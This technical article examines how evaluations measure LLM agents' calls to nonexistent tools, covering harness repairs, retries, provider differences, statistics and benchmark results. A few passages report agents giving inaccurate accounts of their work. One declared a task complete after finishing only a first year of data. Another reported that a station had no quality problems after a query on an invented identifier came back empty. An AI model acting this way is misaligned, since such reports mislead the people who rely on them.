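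Some interfaces use a parser that ignores invented names. In *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025), models wrote the name of every available tool followed by YES or NO, and a parser ran the tools marked YES. If a parser searches only for the listed names, an extra line reading "Web search – YES" has no effect, so the unknown-tool rate is zero here too. The models still selected the wrong set of tools in about one response in eight. Their accuracy averaged 87.5 percent across ten models, compared with 69.1 percent for ordinary structured calls. The tools had no arguments and each test was a single turn, so the comparison covers only the choice of tool.

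### Aliases and silent repair

A harness can also accept an invented name and run a listed tool instead. An alias table might treat `find_document` as another name for `search_docs`. A fuzzy matcher compares an unknown name with each listed one and picks the closest if the difference is small enough. Few people would object to changing `search_doc` to `search_docs`, which takes one added letter. But a matcher loose enough to make the four changes from `search_web` to `search_docs` would have the same effect as the mask in the worked example. The log will contain only `search_docs` unless the harness also records the name the model generated.

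Repairs to arguments are better documented because of a fault that Ronacher investigated in July 2026. The coding agent Pi has an edit tool that takes a list of replacements, each with the fields `oldText` and `newText`. Two newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added fields that the schema doesn't allow, such as `requireUnique`, `matchCase` and `oldText2`. Older Anthropic models and the OpenAI Codex models that Ronacher tested did not. In the invalid calls he inspected, `oldText` and `newText` were correct to the byte. Pi still rejected the calls and asked the model to try again.

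The fault depended heavily on context. Ronacher could produce it only with another user's transcripts, not with a fresh request to edit a file. When he continued that user's session, Opus 4.8 failed around 20 percent of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate, and strict mode eliminated the failure in his runs. The 20 percent comes from one user's session, so it does not estimate how often the model fails in general.

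Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would have hidden the same fault. Ronacher examined its client code and found that it removes unknown fields, converts values to the right type and repairs broken Unicode characters. It also accepts several alternative field names, such as `old_str` for `old_string` and `path` for `file_path`. So an edit with an added `requireUnique` field fails in Pi but would do no visible harm in Claude Code, even though the unknown-tool rate would be zero in both.

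Ronacher hypothesizes that Anthropic trained the newer models in Claude Code or something very like it. If the harness repairs a slightly wrong call, the task still succeeds and the model still gets its reward, so training does little to discourage the error. Claude Code's edit tool has one optional field, and Ronacher guesses that the models learned to include an extra field but not what to call it in Pi's format, which would explain why the invented names varied so much. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic does not publish its training environments. The contrast with older models fits the hypothesis, but other changes between model generations could also explain it.

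A silent repair can also change what a call does. `requireUnique: true` seems to mean that the edit should go ahead only if the old text occurs once. If the harness deletes the field, the edit goes ahead even when the text occurs more than once, unless the tool already checks for uniqueness.

Claude Code does not use strict mode. Ronacher presumes that this is because Anthropic limits the complexity of tool definitions, and requests that exceed the limit fail. He had been sceptical of constrained decoding because it can lower the quality of a model's output, but the Pi fault made him more favourable to it.

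### Rejection and retry

Invented tool names are easiest to count when the call is rejected, because the log normally contains both the name and the error. But an evaluator who scores only a task's final result will miss any invented name that the model recovered from.

Automatic retries can hide many more calls to nonexistent tools. Suppose a model names a nonexistent tool in 10 percent of attempts, and a harness allows three attempts but logs only the last. If the attempts were independent, all three would fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, so the logged rate would be 0.1 percent. Real attempts are not independent. An error message that lists the real tools probably makes another invented name less likely, while a model with a strong prior for a particular name may well repeat it if given the same prompt again. But the logged rate will nearly always be lower than the rate at which the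 model invents tool names.

Evaluations routinely retry failed requests. Johnson and colleagues discarded API errors, rate limits and timeouts and tried again "until clean responses were obtained". This is right for a timeout, which has nothing to do with the model's choice of tool. But two of their ten models were Gemini models, and Google's servers can answer an invalid call with a failure code. If an evaluation script treats that code as an API error, it discards the model's invalid calls along with the network failures.

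### One model, many providers

Open-weight models offer a direct test of how much the surrounding software contributes, because many companies run the same weights. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to each provider of Kimi K2 and checks how many of the responses containing tool calls pass schema validation. Some results for the K2-0905 version, from 15 November 2025, were:

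| Provider or software | Responses with tool calls | Passed validation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.47% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.00% |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 928 | 73.13% |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 71.96% |

Of the 16 services in the full results, eight scored above 99 percent, six scored between 71 and 77 percent, and two fell between these groups. One would expect this split if some providers had switched on a feature that others lacked. The most likely candidate is constrained decoding, which Moonshot recommends to providers under the name "guided encoding", but the scores alone can't confirm this.

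The vLLM investigation supports this reading. Some of its 318 failures were calls to tools that the current request did not declare. In one, the model called an image generator, `img_gen`, that appeared only in the chat history. Moonshot's own service uses a component called the "Enforcer" to restrict the model to tokens that correspond to the tools in the request, and vLLM had no equivalent at the time. Moonshot's zero is therefore partly due to the Enforcer. The 318 failures also include errors in arguments, so vLLM's unknown-tool rate was above zero and below 24 percent, and the published figures do not narrow it further.

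An earlier run in the same investigation shows how a low error count can mislead. vLLM initially omitted the part of the prompt that cues the model to begin its reply, and the model mostly continued the conversation in plain prose. Only 248 responses contained tool calls, and 30 of those (12 percent) failed validation. After the repairs, 1,325 responses contained tool calls and 24 percent failed. The error rate doubled and the number of errors rose tenfold because the model was now making the calls it could get wrong.

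Groq's perfect score means that every call was valid, but the model called tools in noticeably different situations than it did on Moonshot's own service. Moonshot also scores how closely each provider's decisions to call a tool match those on its service, and it considers 80 percent acceptable for this model. Groq scored 69.52 percent.

These differences can also affect comparisons between interfaces. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, Kimi K2 gained more than 50 percentage points when it switched from structured calls to the YES/NO format, the largest improvement mentioned. They ran their open-weight models through Together, which had the lowest score in Moonshot's test of K2-0905. Part of the gain may have come from avoiding Together's handling of structured calls, but this evidence is only suggestive because Moonshot tested a different version of the model.

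Other models have this problem too. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that a provider's incorrect prompt formatting will, at a minimum, make function calling worse. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which introduced a successor to the verifier, reported widespread differences between the company's own service and others. The company worried that users could not tell a defect in the model from a mistake in running it.

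### What an evaluation needs to log

To interpret a zero, a reader needs to know what the model generated before any software changed it. For each attempt, an evaluator could keep a record like this:

```json
{
  "offered": ["read_file", "search_docs", "send_email"],
  "provider": "vLLM 0.11.0",
  "constrained": {"name": false, "arguments": true},
  "raw_output": "{\"name\": \"search_doc\", \"arguments\": {\"query\": \"refund period\"}}",
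  "name_after_repair": "search_docs",
  "attempt": 1,
  "finish_reason": "tool_calls",
  "outcome": "executed"
}
```

With the raw output, someone else can repeat the count using a different parser and find calls that the first parser missed. Storing the name before and after repair allows near misses to be reported separately. Numbering the attempts and keeping the failed ones prevents retries from removing mistakes from the record. The decoding field needs separate entries for names and arguments, and should record what the provider actually applied, because OpenAI's Responses interface can fall back to best effort without an error.

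If the software constrained the tool names, the evaluator can rerun a sample of the tasks without the constraint. With an open-weight model, the evaluator can also record the probabilities before masking, which in the worked example would show the 0.70 for `search_web`. With a closed model, the vendor runs the sampler and the first parser, and may not return the raw text. An outside evaluator can then log only the settings, the finish reasons and the date, and should report the result as a rate for the vendor's service.

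## How the rate is calculated and what it has been for different models

An evaluator with a complete log can calculate the rate by dividing the number of unknown-tool calls by a total, but the choice of total can change the rate more than a hundredfold.

### Calls, tasks and tempting occasions

Suppose the office assistant attempts 100 tasks and makes 40 calls in each. Ten of the tasks need a tool that is not on its list, such as a web search. The assistant invents a tool in eight of those ten tasks and makes 20 unknown-tool calls altogether. An evaluator could report any of these rates:

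| Rate | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per call | unknown-tool calls / attempted calls | 20 / 4,000 = 0.5% |
| Per task | tasks with at least one unknown-tool call / tasks | 8 / 100 = 8% |
| Per occasion | occasions on which the agent invented a tool / occasions on which invention was tempting | 8 / 10 = 80% |

The per-call rate takes the least judgement to calculate, but an agent can lower it without making fewer calls to nonexistent tools. If the assistant repeated every valid call, its per-call rate would fall to about 0.25 percent.

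The per-task rate is closer to what a user notices, and it rises with the length of the tasks. If every call has the same independent probability p of naming a nonexistent tool, the share of k-call tasks with at least one such call is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.5 percent and k = 40, this is 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18 percent. It would be 2.5 percent with 5 calls per task and 53 percent with 150. The assistant's actual figure is 8 percent because its 20 unknown-tool calls fell in only eight tasks.

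*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, shows the same gap in real results, although it counts invented facts rather than invented tools. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, 0.03 to 2.38 percent of individual claims were hallucinated, but 0.9 to 47.0 percent of responses contained at least one hallucinated claim.

To calculate a rate per occasion, the evaluator must first decide which requests count as tempting. One choice is a request that no listed tool can satisfy. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) introduced a small benchmark of this kind, SimpleToolHalluBench, which tests whether agents hold back when they have no appropriate tool. It counts calls to irrelevant real tools as well as invented ones. Qi and colleagues similarly count any call as an error, and no call as correct, when no listed tool matches the request. Neither figure is a rate of invented names alone.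 An evaluator could also use requests for which the model has a strong prior for a tool name that conflicts with the list.

Some rates leave calls to invented tool names out of the denominator. Sigdel and Baral calculate an "interface misuse rate" over all tool calls, but a "semantic misuse rate" over only the calls that fit their schemas. An agent could therefore have a low semantic misuse rate because most of its poor calls were malformed and were excluded.

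The denominator can also be zero. Soni kept three of 22 models off the main leaderboard. Two of these, GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, produced no clean executed calls on tasks that required a tool, so their error rate per executed call would be 0 / 0. A script that turned this into 0 would rank them as perfect. In several cases, the final answer still cited a tool by name, with a phrase such as "Per", and gave plausible values. Soni suspects that the parser may have lost some of Mistral-7B's calls.

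Evaluators also average in different ways. Suppose the assistant makes two calls in one task, one of them to an invented tool, and 98 valid calls in another. Pooling the calls gives a rate of 1 percent, while averaging the two tasks' rates (50 percent and 0 percent) gives 25 percent. The most useful figures to publish are the raw counts of unknown-tool calls, all attempted calls, affected tasks and all tasks, because readers can use them to calculate whichever rate they need.

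### What a count of zero rules out

An agent with a small but real tendency to invent tools will sometimes get through a whole benchmark without doing so. If it names a nonexistent tool with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

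The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

| Independent trials, none with an invented tool | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 104 | 2.8% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Because calls within one task are not independent, 2,000 clean calls may not be much stronger evidence than 104 clean tasks, especially if the calls come from fewer than 104 tasks. Calls in the same task share a request, a tool list and a name prior, so a task that leads the model to call a nonexistent tool once will probably do so again. Earlier calls also stay in the conversation, where the model may copy them. Error messages that list the real tools make repeats less likely.

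Errors seem to cluster strongly in some runs. *StateMirror*, which counts much more than invented tool names as hallucinated calls, found at least one such call in 46.6 percent of failed coding runs and 32.3 percent of successful ones. The affected runs averaged 5.3 and 3.1 of these calls, respectively. If the calls had been spread at random across runs of similar length, the averages would have been 1.3 and 1.2. Differences in run length probably explain some of the gap, but are unlikely to explain the fourfold excess in failed runs.

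Survey statisticians correct for clustering by replacing n with a smaller, effective number of trials:

n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of calls per task, and ρ is the correlation between calls in the same task, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all the same). For 2,000 clean calls from 50 tasks of 40 calls each, the upper limit depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Effective trials | 95% upper limit |
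|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | 408 | 0.73% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

A log with no unknown-tool calls can't be used to estimate ρ, because it has no errors to correlate, so the cautious choice is to treat each task as one trial. Even then, the limit applies only to tasks like those in the test.

### MCP-Bench

Early published rates were often high. *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reported "invalid selection rates" from 0.54 percent for GPT-4o to 42.16 percent for Llama 3 70B. Part of that gap probably came from the setup, because the closed models mostly used OpenAI's native calling format and the open ones worked from a written prompt. The rate for DeepSeek's chat model rose from 0.56 to 16.87 percent when a tree search replaced a step-by-step loop. These figures are now mainly of historical interest.

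The best set of rates for many models on one test comes from *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, August 2025), which gave 20 models 104 tasks on 28 real MCP servers with 250 tools between them. In a typical task, the agent has to plan a week-long hiking loop from Denver, with driving times, park alerts and weather forecasts. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the tasks around chains of compatible tools, then rewrote them as ordinary requests without tool names. Each task came with ten distractor servers, which added more than 100 irrelevant tools to the list. Agents had up to 20 rounds and could make several calls in each.

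Wang and colleagues define the valid tool name rate over the set E of all the calls an agent makes:

R_valid = |{e ∈ E : tool(e) ∈ T_available}| / |E|

R_valid is the share of calls that name a tool in the available set, so the unknown-tool rate per call is 1 − R_valid. A call to a real tool on a distractor server appears to count as valid, since that tool is also in the set. Schema compliance is calculated only over calls with valid names, so an invented name cannot lower it.

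Valid name rates ranged from 96.0 percent for Amazon's Nova Micro to 100.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The table shows some of these as unknown-tool rates, along with each unknown-tool rate multiplied by the average number of calls per task.

| Model | Unknown-tool rate | Calls per task | Unknown-tool calls per task (approximate) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | 4.0% | 58.1 | 2.3 | 0.508 |
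| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 155.6 | 6.1 | 0.428 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.3% | 43.0 | 1.0 | 0.692 |
| o3 | 0.7% | 28.3 | 0.2 | 0.715 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.4% | 55.9 | 0.2 | 0.495 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 44.2 | 0.0 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 78.9 | 0.0 | 0.749 |

Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B have almost the same rate per call, but Llama 3.1 8B made more than twice as many unknown-tool calls per task because it made many more calls overall. The rate for o3 is nearly double that of Llama 3.2 90B, but the two models made about the same number of unknown-tool calls per task.

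A low rate did not guarantee a good agent. Llama 3.2 90B got 99.6 percent of names right and gpt-oss-120b only 97.7 percent, but their overall scores were 0.495 and 0.692. Llama's weaknesses were elsewhere. It had the lowest schema compliance of all 20 models, at 85.0 percent, and scored about half as well as gpt-oss-120b on completing the task and on handling dependencies between steps. (In their discussion, Wang and colleagues list gpt-oss-120b among the models above 98 percent for valid names, but the rate in their results is 97.7 percent.)

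Across all 20 models, the rate of valid names correlates moderately with the overall score, with a rank correlation of about 0.46. Very little of this can come from how Wang and colleagues calculate the score. The published numbers fit an equal average of four parts, one of which is itself the average of valid names, schema compliance and successful execution. Valid names would then make up a twelfth of the score, and their full range, from 96.0 to 100.0 percent, would change it by only about 0.003. The correlation probably arises because better models tend to be better at both copying names and planning, with large exceptions such as Llama 3.2 90B and gpt-oss-120b.

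The models seem to have written their calls as ordinary text. The benchmark's prompt lists the available tools and asks for a plan in JSON, and the benchmark does not appear to use the vendors' native calling interfaces. If so, vendor settings that constrain tool names, such as Anthropic's strict mode, had no effect, and Claude Sonnet 4 probably reached 100.0 percent without them. The same setup may have put gpt-oss-120b at a disadvantage, since OpenAI trained it on a special calling format.

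Assuming one run per task, the average call counts imply that Claude Sonnet 4 made about 4,560 calls and GPT-5 about 8,200. If the rates pool all calls, a rate rounded to 100.0 percent could still include two invented tool names for Claude Sonnet 4 and three for GPT-5. If Claude Sonnet 4 invented none, the upper limit on its true rate is 0.07 percent of calls, treating calls as independent, or 2.8 percent of tasks, treating each task as one trial.

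Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why the more cautious limit is preferable. It also had 100.0 percent valid names on the 56 tasks that used a single server, over roughly 1,750 calls. Treating those calls as independent would give an upper limit of 0.17 percent on its unknown-tool rate. On the 48 tasks that needed two or three servers, the rate was 1.3 percent, more than seven times that limit. Either its calls were far from independent or the harder tasks caused errors that the easier ones did not, and probably both. Mistral Small, however, had a higher rate of valid names on the multi-server tasks (97.2 percent) than on the single-server tasks (95.7 percent).

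Wang and colleagues conclude that schema compliance and valid tool naming "have largely converged across models", and that basic execution is no longer the main bottleneck. This is well supported for the strongest models, which scored much lower on planning than on naming. For the weaker models, it depends on whether errors are counted per call or per task. Nova Micro named a valid tool in 96 percent of its calls but still invented more than two names in an average task. If its errors had been independent, they would have affected about 91 percent of tasks.

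### The Tool Decathlon

*The Tool Decathlon*, from October 2025, is a harder test with less precise data on wrong tool names. It has 108 tasks across 32 applications and 604 tools. In each task, the agent has between 28 and 128 tools, 69.9 on average, and up to 100 turns. A program checks the final state of the software, such as whether the right students received the right grades.

Although the benchmark groups invented names with errors from running real tools, a chart plots the two separately for each model. The chart shows "presence ratios", without printed values or a stated denominator. Each ratio could be the share of calls with an error or the share of runs with at least one. With around 20 turns in a run, these might differ by a factor of ten or more. The accompanying text says only that "leading models produce few tool name errors". This is good evidence that the errors were uncommon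 in strong models, but it does not give a rate to compare with MCP-Bench's.

The Tool Decathlon's harness uses software that, by default, ends a run when a model calls a nonexistent tool. The Tool Decathlon changed this so that the model receives the error and continues. An agent could therefore make several such calls in one run instead of only one.

Across models, success rates were not significantly linked to how often running real tools produced errors, and the paper suggests that wrong names are more likely to affect the final score. Within most individual models, runs with tool-calling errors succeeded less often than runs without them, and the difference was largest for GPT-5. These findings are compatible because the first compares different models and the second compares runs of the same model. The second finding doesn't show that errors cause failure, because difficult tasks require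 more calls, which creates more opportunities for errors, and agents fail those tasks more often anyway.

The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6 percent of tasks. If the statement about leading models applies to it, most of its failures must have had causes other than calls to nonexistent tools. The paper's examples include agents that overlooked many of the items they should have processed. In one, Grok Code Fast 1 had to analyse a decade of music charts but declared the task complete after finishing only the first year. Every call in such a run could have a valid tool name.

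### Small models with and without reasoning

More recent figures show that small models can still invent tool names very often, and that reasoning before each call can nearly eliminate the problem. Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, tested the 4B and 9B versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (about 4 and 9 billion parameters) on 200 tasks that used tools for finance, research planning, supply chains and music search. Agents had up to eight turns, and a sandbox returned an error message whenever they named an unregistered tool.

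Ouajdi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on 1,000 examples. They built each example by running a sequence of tools successfully and then writing a request to match it. In "masked" training, the models learned only from the tool calls and final answers. In "full" training, they also learned from reasoning that another model had added afterwards to explain the calls.

| Model | Unregistered-tool rate (± standard error) | Calls per task | Tasks with a final answer |
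|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no reasoning | 18.05 ± 2.69% | 7.11 | 21.0% |
| 4B, reasoning | 3.19 ± 0.72% | 6.37 | 41.0% |
| 4B, masked training | 0.23 ± 0.16% | 5.33 | 59.5% |
| 4B, full training | 0.50 ± 0.50% | 4.99 | 35.0% |
| 9B, no reasoning | 17.25 ± 2.63% | 6.80 | 25.0% |
| 9B, reasoning | 0.08 ± 0.08% | 5.52 | 53.5% |
| 9B, masked training | 0.07 ± 0.07% | 4.04 | 86.0% |
| 9B, full training | 0.06 ± 0.06% | 6.68 | 17.5% |

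Reasoning greatly reduced the rate in both models, and in the 9B model it left almost nothing for training to improve. The sandbox ignored any call a model drafted in its reasoning, so a model could write an invented tool name there, notice the mistake and call a real tool instead without raising the rate.

The rates are averages over tasks, so their standard errors help show how the invented names were spread across tasks. When exactly one task has a rate above zero, the standard error equals the average, as it does in four rows of the table. One invented name among eight calls in a single task would produce an average of 12.5 / 200 = 0.06 percent. One among seven would produce 0.07 percent, and one among six 0.08 percent. The 0.50 percent fits a single task in which every call named an unregistered tool. Counted by task, these four agents therefore seem to have had the same rate, 1 in 200,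 and their averages differ because the share of calls with invented names differed in that one task.

Without reasoning, the 4B model must have called almost nothing but unregistered tools in about a fifth of the tasks and almost none in the others. Its standard error was 2.69 points, close to the maximum of about 2.73 that is possible for 200 task rates with an average of 18.05 percent. If each of its roughly seven calls per task had carried an independent 18 percent risk, about three quarters of tasks would have contained at least one unregistered name. The 9B model had the same pattern. One likely reason is that Ouajdi and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, so a model that did not adapt to the error message could easily have repeated the same name until it ran out of turns. With reasoning, the 4B model's errors were more scattered, which suggests that it often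 recovered.

The two fine-tuned 9B agents had nearly the same unregistered-tool rate, but one gave a final answer in 86.0 percent of tasks and the other in only 17.5 percent. Almost all of the weaker agent's calls succeeded, and it averaged 6.68 calls per task, against 4.04 for the stronger agent. It probably kept calling real tools until it reached the eight-turn limit. Even the stronger agent's answers were often poor, matching on average only 8.25 percent of the numbers in the reference answers.

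The low rates after training also come from held-out tasks that use the same tool collections as the training examples, so they may not hold for other collections.

Ouajdi and colleagues report one rate of 0.000, for a fine-tuned 4B model in a separate comparison with another method of generating training data. This was 0.003 lower than the rate before fine-tuning, which implies a starting rate of 0.3 percent. That is about a tenth of the 3.19 percent in the main test, so the two tests were probably quite different, and the zero should not be compared with the other rates.

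### Newer models and all-zero results

The models in MCP-Bench and the Tool Decathlon date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. Newer benchmarks often focus on other errors. *AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 270 escape-room puzzles. The agent sees some tools only after solving earlier steps, so the list of offered tools grows during the task.

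Guo and colleagues sorted failed calls into categories, including references to a tool or item that does not exist. These typically occur because the model invented a name or confused a general template with the specific object in the puzzle. The paper gives no counts for this category, but it does give counts per puzzle for missing arguments, operations on the wrong type of object, and malformed calls. On puzzles with 20 linked tools and items, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted a required argument 0.3 times per puzzle, over about 101 calls, and solved 71.0 percent of the puzzles. GPT-5 made the same error 10.9 times, over about 120 calls, and solved 20.0 percent. The models therefore differed greatly in how often they omitted arguments, but these figures do not show whether either model invented tools.

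In the renaming experiment by Qi and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol, a model from late 2026, had a combined error rate of 3.9 percent with the original tool names. This is an upper limit on the share of requests with an unknown-tool call. The model's reasoning mode was off, which could well have raised the error rate, given the effect of reasoning in the Qwen models.

If a study reports no unknown-tool calls for any of its models, the number of models makes the result seem more certain than it is. Suppose ten models each attempt the same 50 tasks without inventing a tool. Over those 500 runs, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate at 0.6 percent. But all ten models saw the same requests and the same tool lists. If none of the 50 requests was likely to lead to an invented tool, an eleventh model would probably also have scored zero, and the result would still be weak evidence about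 any other request. Counting tasks instead of runs gives an upper limit of 5.8 percent. Adding ten more models would not change that limit, but adding 50 varied tasks would lower it to about 3 percent.

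## What the rate says about the quality of the interface

A tool interface consists of the names, descriptions and schemas that a harness shows a model, plus the results and errors it returns. Whether a zero rate of calls to nonexistent tools by capable models is evidence of a good interface depends on which defects lead models to invent names, and on how often a defective interface would also have a zero rate.

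### What a well-specified interface contains

An interface is well specified if it has all six properties in this table. The examples are defects the office assistant's interface might have.

| Property | Example of a defect | Does the defect lead to invented names? |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct names | The list contains both `search_docs` and `docs_search` | Occasionally, but it mostly leads to wrong-tool calls |
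| Descriptions that separate one tool from another | Two search tools both have the description "Searches" | Occasionally, but it mostly leads to wrong-tool calls |
| Typed and bounded arguments | `limit` accepts any text | No |
| Stated preconditions and effects | Nothing says that `send_email` sends at once, without saving a draft | No |
| Informative errors | Every failed call returns "Error 400" | Only after a first mistake, when the model may repeat the invented name |
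| Enough tools for the tasks | Users ask about competitors, but there is no web search | Yes |

An evaluator can check each property without running a model, although judging whether there are enough tools requires a list of likely tasks. The unknown-tool rate is direct evidence of whether there are enough tools, and weaker evidence about the quality of names, descriptions and errors. It provides almost no evidence about arguments, preconditions or effects.

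Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends giving each tool a clear, distinct purpose, grouping related tools under a shared prefix, and giving arguments specific names, such as `user_id` instead of `user`. It also recommends strict data models and error messages that explain how to fix the call.

Few real interfaces meet this standard. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 856 tools on 103 MCP servers. They had three language models score each description from 1 to 5 on its purpose, usage guidelines, limitations, argument explanations, length and examples. An average below 3 on any of these counted as a defect. They found at least one defect in 97.1 percent of descriptions, and 56 percent did not state the tool's purpose clearly. The rubric is strict, since it requires at least three or four sentences, which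 a tool like `read_file` hardly needs, but the finding about unclear purposes is harder to dismiss.

MCP-Bench also used real MCP servers, and two of the models it tested used valid tool names 100.0 percent of the time. Unless those servers were much better documented than most, the models copied names correctly from tool lists with many poor descriptions. A strong model can therefore probably avoid calling nonexistent tools even when the interface is badly specified.

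### The case for reading a zero as a sign of clarity

A model often invents a tool because it needs something that the list does not appear to offer. Either the list has no such tool, or the model does not recognise it from its name and description. If agents never invent a tool across hundreds of varied tasks, including unusual ones, and the harness does not block or repair their calls, they must nearly always have found a listed tool that looked suitable. That would be real evidence that the tools are clearly described and the list is reasonably complete.

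A low rate of calls to nonexistent tools is some evidence of a good interface, because a poor interface can cause agents to invent tool names. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) lists ambiguous tool names, overlapping tools and missing argument types among the defects that can cause agents to fabricate tool use. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, a renaming method greatly reduced calls to nonexistent tools in small models. The new names also helped models recognise when no listed tool was suitable, raising Llama-3.2-3B's score on a test of this ability from 43.6 to 60.6 percent and Qwen2.5-3B's from 83.6 to 86.2 percent.

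However, a rate of zero may be due more to the model than to the interface. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) compared two models on 309 computer tasks that they could carry out by clicking on the screen or by calling tools. The model without reasoning called nonexistent tools 97 times, and the reasoning model never did. A test of only the reasoning model would have recorded a zero, even though the interface gave the other model serious trouble. All 97 calls came from two tasks, so a test without those two would have recorded a zero for both models.

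### Changing schemas and arguments

Experiments that change only the interface show which errors depend on it. Sigdel and Baral described an agent's tools to it in three forms: ordinary prose, a JSON schema, and a JSON schema with detailed error messages for invalid calls. They generated the prose and the schemas from a single source so that both contained the same information. The agent had to diagnose software faults from logs, metrics and configuration files within a limit of 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps.

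| Average count | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the tool's contract | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that did not help with the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

If these categories don't overlap, the totals are 6.86 with prose and 6.75 with schemas. The average budget was 7 steps, so the agent wasted almost every step in all three conditions. Schemas mostly replaced invalid calls with valid calls that achieved nothing.

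This small pilot shows that a measure of contract violations can improve a great deal while the agent gets no closer to finishing its tasks. It used eight tasks and one very weak model, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which solved none of them. It therefore provides little evidence about how schemas would affect a capable agent. It also doesn't show that detailed errors are useless, because a model this small may not be able to act on them.

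Invented arguments can do damage even when every call has a valid tool name. Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, built twelve tools for analysing simulated production data and asked Qwen3-32B 72 ordinary questions about plants in six industries. A typical question was about the main failures at "the bonding station", whose identifier in the database was `S4`. When the tools accepted any text as an identifier, the model made one up, such as `BOND-1`, in 31 of the 72 calls (43 percent). When the schema listed the permitted identifiers, along with information about each station, the model made up none.

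In the incident that prompted the experiment, a query for `BOND-1` returned no rows. The agent reported that the bonding station had no quality problems, but the station had the highest rate of quality reports on the line that week.

Chethan thinks that a plain list of permitted values would have prevented most of the invented identifiers, but the experiment did not test one. A bare list from `S1` to `S6` would not show which station does the bonding, so a model might replace `BOND-1` with the real identifier of the wrong station. Chethan's table counts 27 empty results separately from the 31 invented identifiers, but according to the text, 27 of those 31 came back empty. In both, only 14 of the 72 free-text queries gave correct results.

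### Changing descriptions

Hasan and colleagues describe a typical problem with a tool that fetches historical share prices. Its description included an instruction to use either `period` or "start and end", but did not define `start` or `end` as arguments or give a date format. When users asked about events around the previous March, the model used `period` and downloaded several years of data. After the developers switched to a version that defined `start_date` and `end_date`, the model requested only the dates it needed. Both versions used the same tool name, so the unknown-tool rate would have been zero before and after the repair.

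They then had a language model rewrite real descriptions to fill in the missing parts, and tested the rewrites on a benchmark of tasks that use MCP servers. Success rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points. But agents took 67 percent more steps, and performance fell in about one in six combinations of model and subject area. Shorter rewrites often worked as well as full ones, and leaving out the examples did no significant harm.

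Larger gains are possible when tasks require several tools in sequence. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, trained a model to rewrite descriptions but left the schemas alone. The rewrites covered five matters:

- when to use the tool, and when to use a similar one instead
- which values must come from another tool
- what the tool returns
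- which values each argument accepts
- which arguments belong together or exclude each other

For each of these, fewer than 12 percent of the original descriptions contained the information. One tool for scoring an area's walkability had the description "Get Walk Score". The text for its `format` argument came from an unrelated film database and listed the choices "movie, series, episode". With the new descriptions, GPT-4.1's success on multi-step requests rose from 33.5 to 44.6 percent. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model tested on a different benchmark, gained at most 1.4 points.

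In another example, a tool called `publication_year.find` looked up the year a scientific work was published. When asked about Newton's law of gravitation, an agent called the right tool with "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title. The lookup needed the formal title of Newton's book, the *Principia*, but the tool's original description did not include this requirement.

Other experiments suggest that descriptions mainly affect which listed tool a model calls. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) measured how defects introduced into descriptions affected tool selection. Defects in the explanation of a tool's function had the largest effect, 11.6 percent, followed by inaccuracies at 8.8 percent. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025) found that some edits to a tool's description greatly increased how often models chose it over competing tools. A company could therefore get models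 to choose its tool more often without making the interface clearer.

Description quality also affects routing errors, in which a system uses a capability it shouldn't or fails to use one it should. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) measured both kinds of error in a production system that chooses among "skills", packaged sets of instructions for particular jobs. One rewrite by a language model achieved most of the available improvement, in a comparison that included descriptions people had tuned by hand. This suggests that basic description repairs can take little effort.

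Wording can determine whether a model uses a tool at all. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 called a tool in 45, 92 or 77 percent of problems about graphs, depending on which of three descriptions it saw. A description that discourages calls can make a tool less useful and still reduce the count of unknown-tool calls, because the model makes fewer calls in which it could invent a name.

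### Changing errors and adding tools

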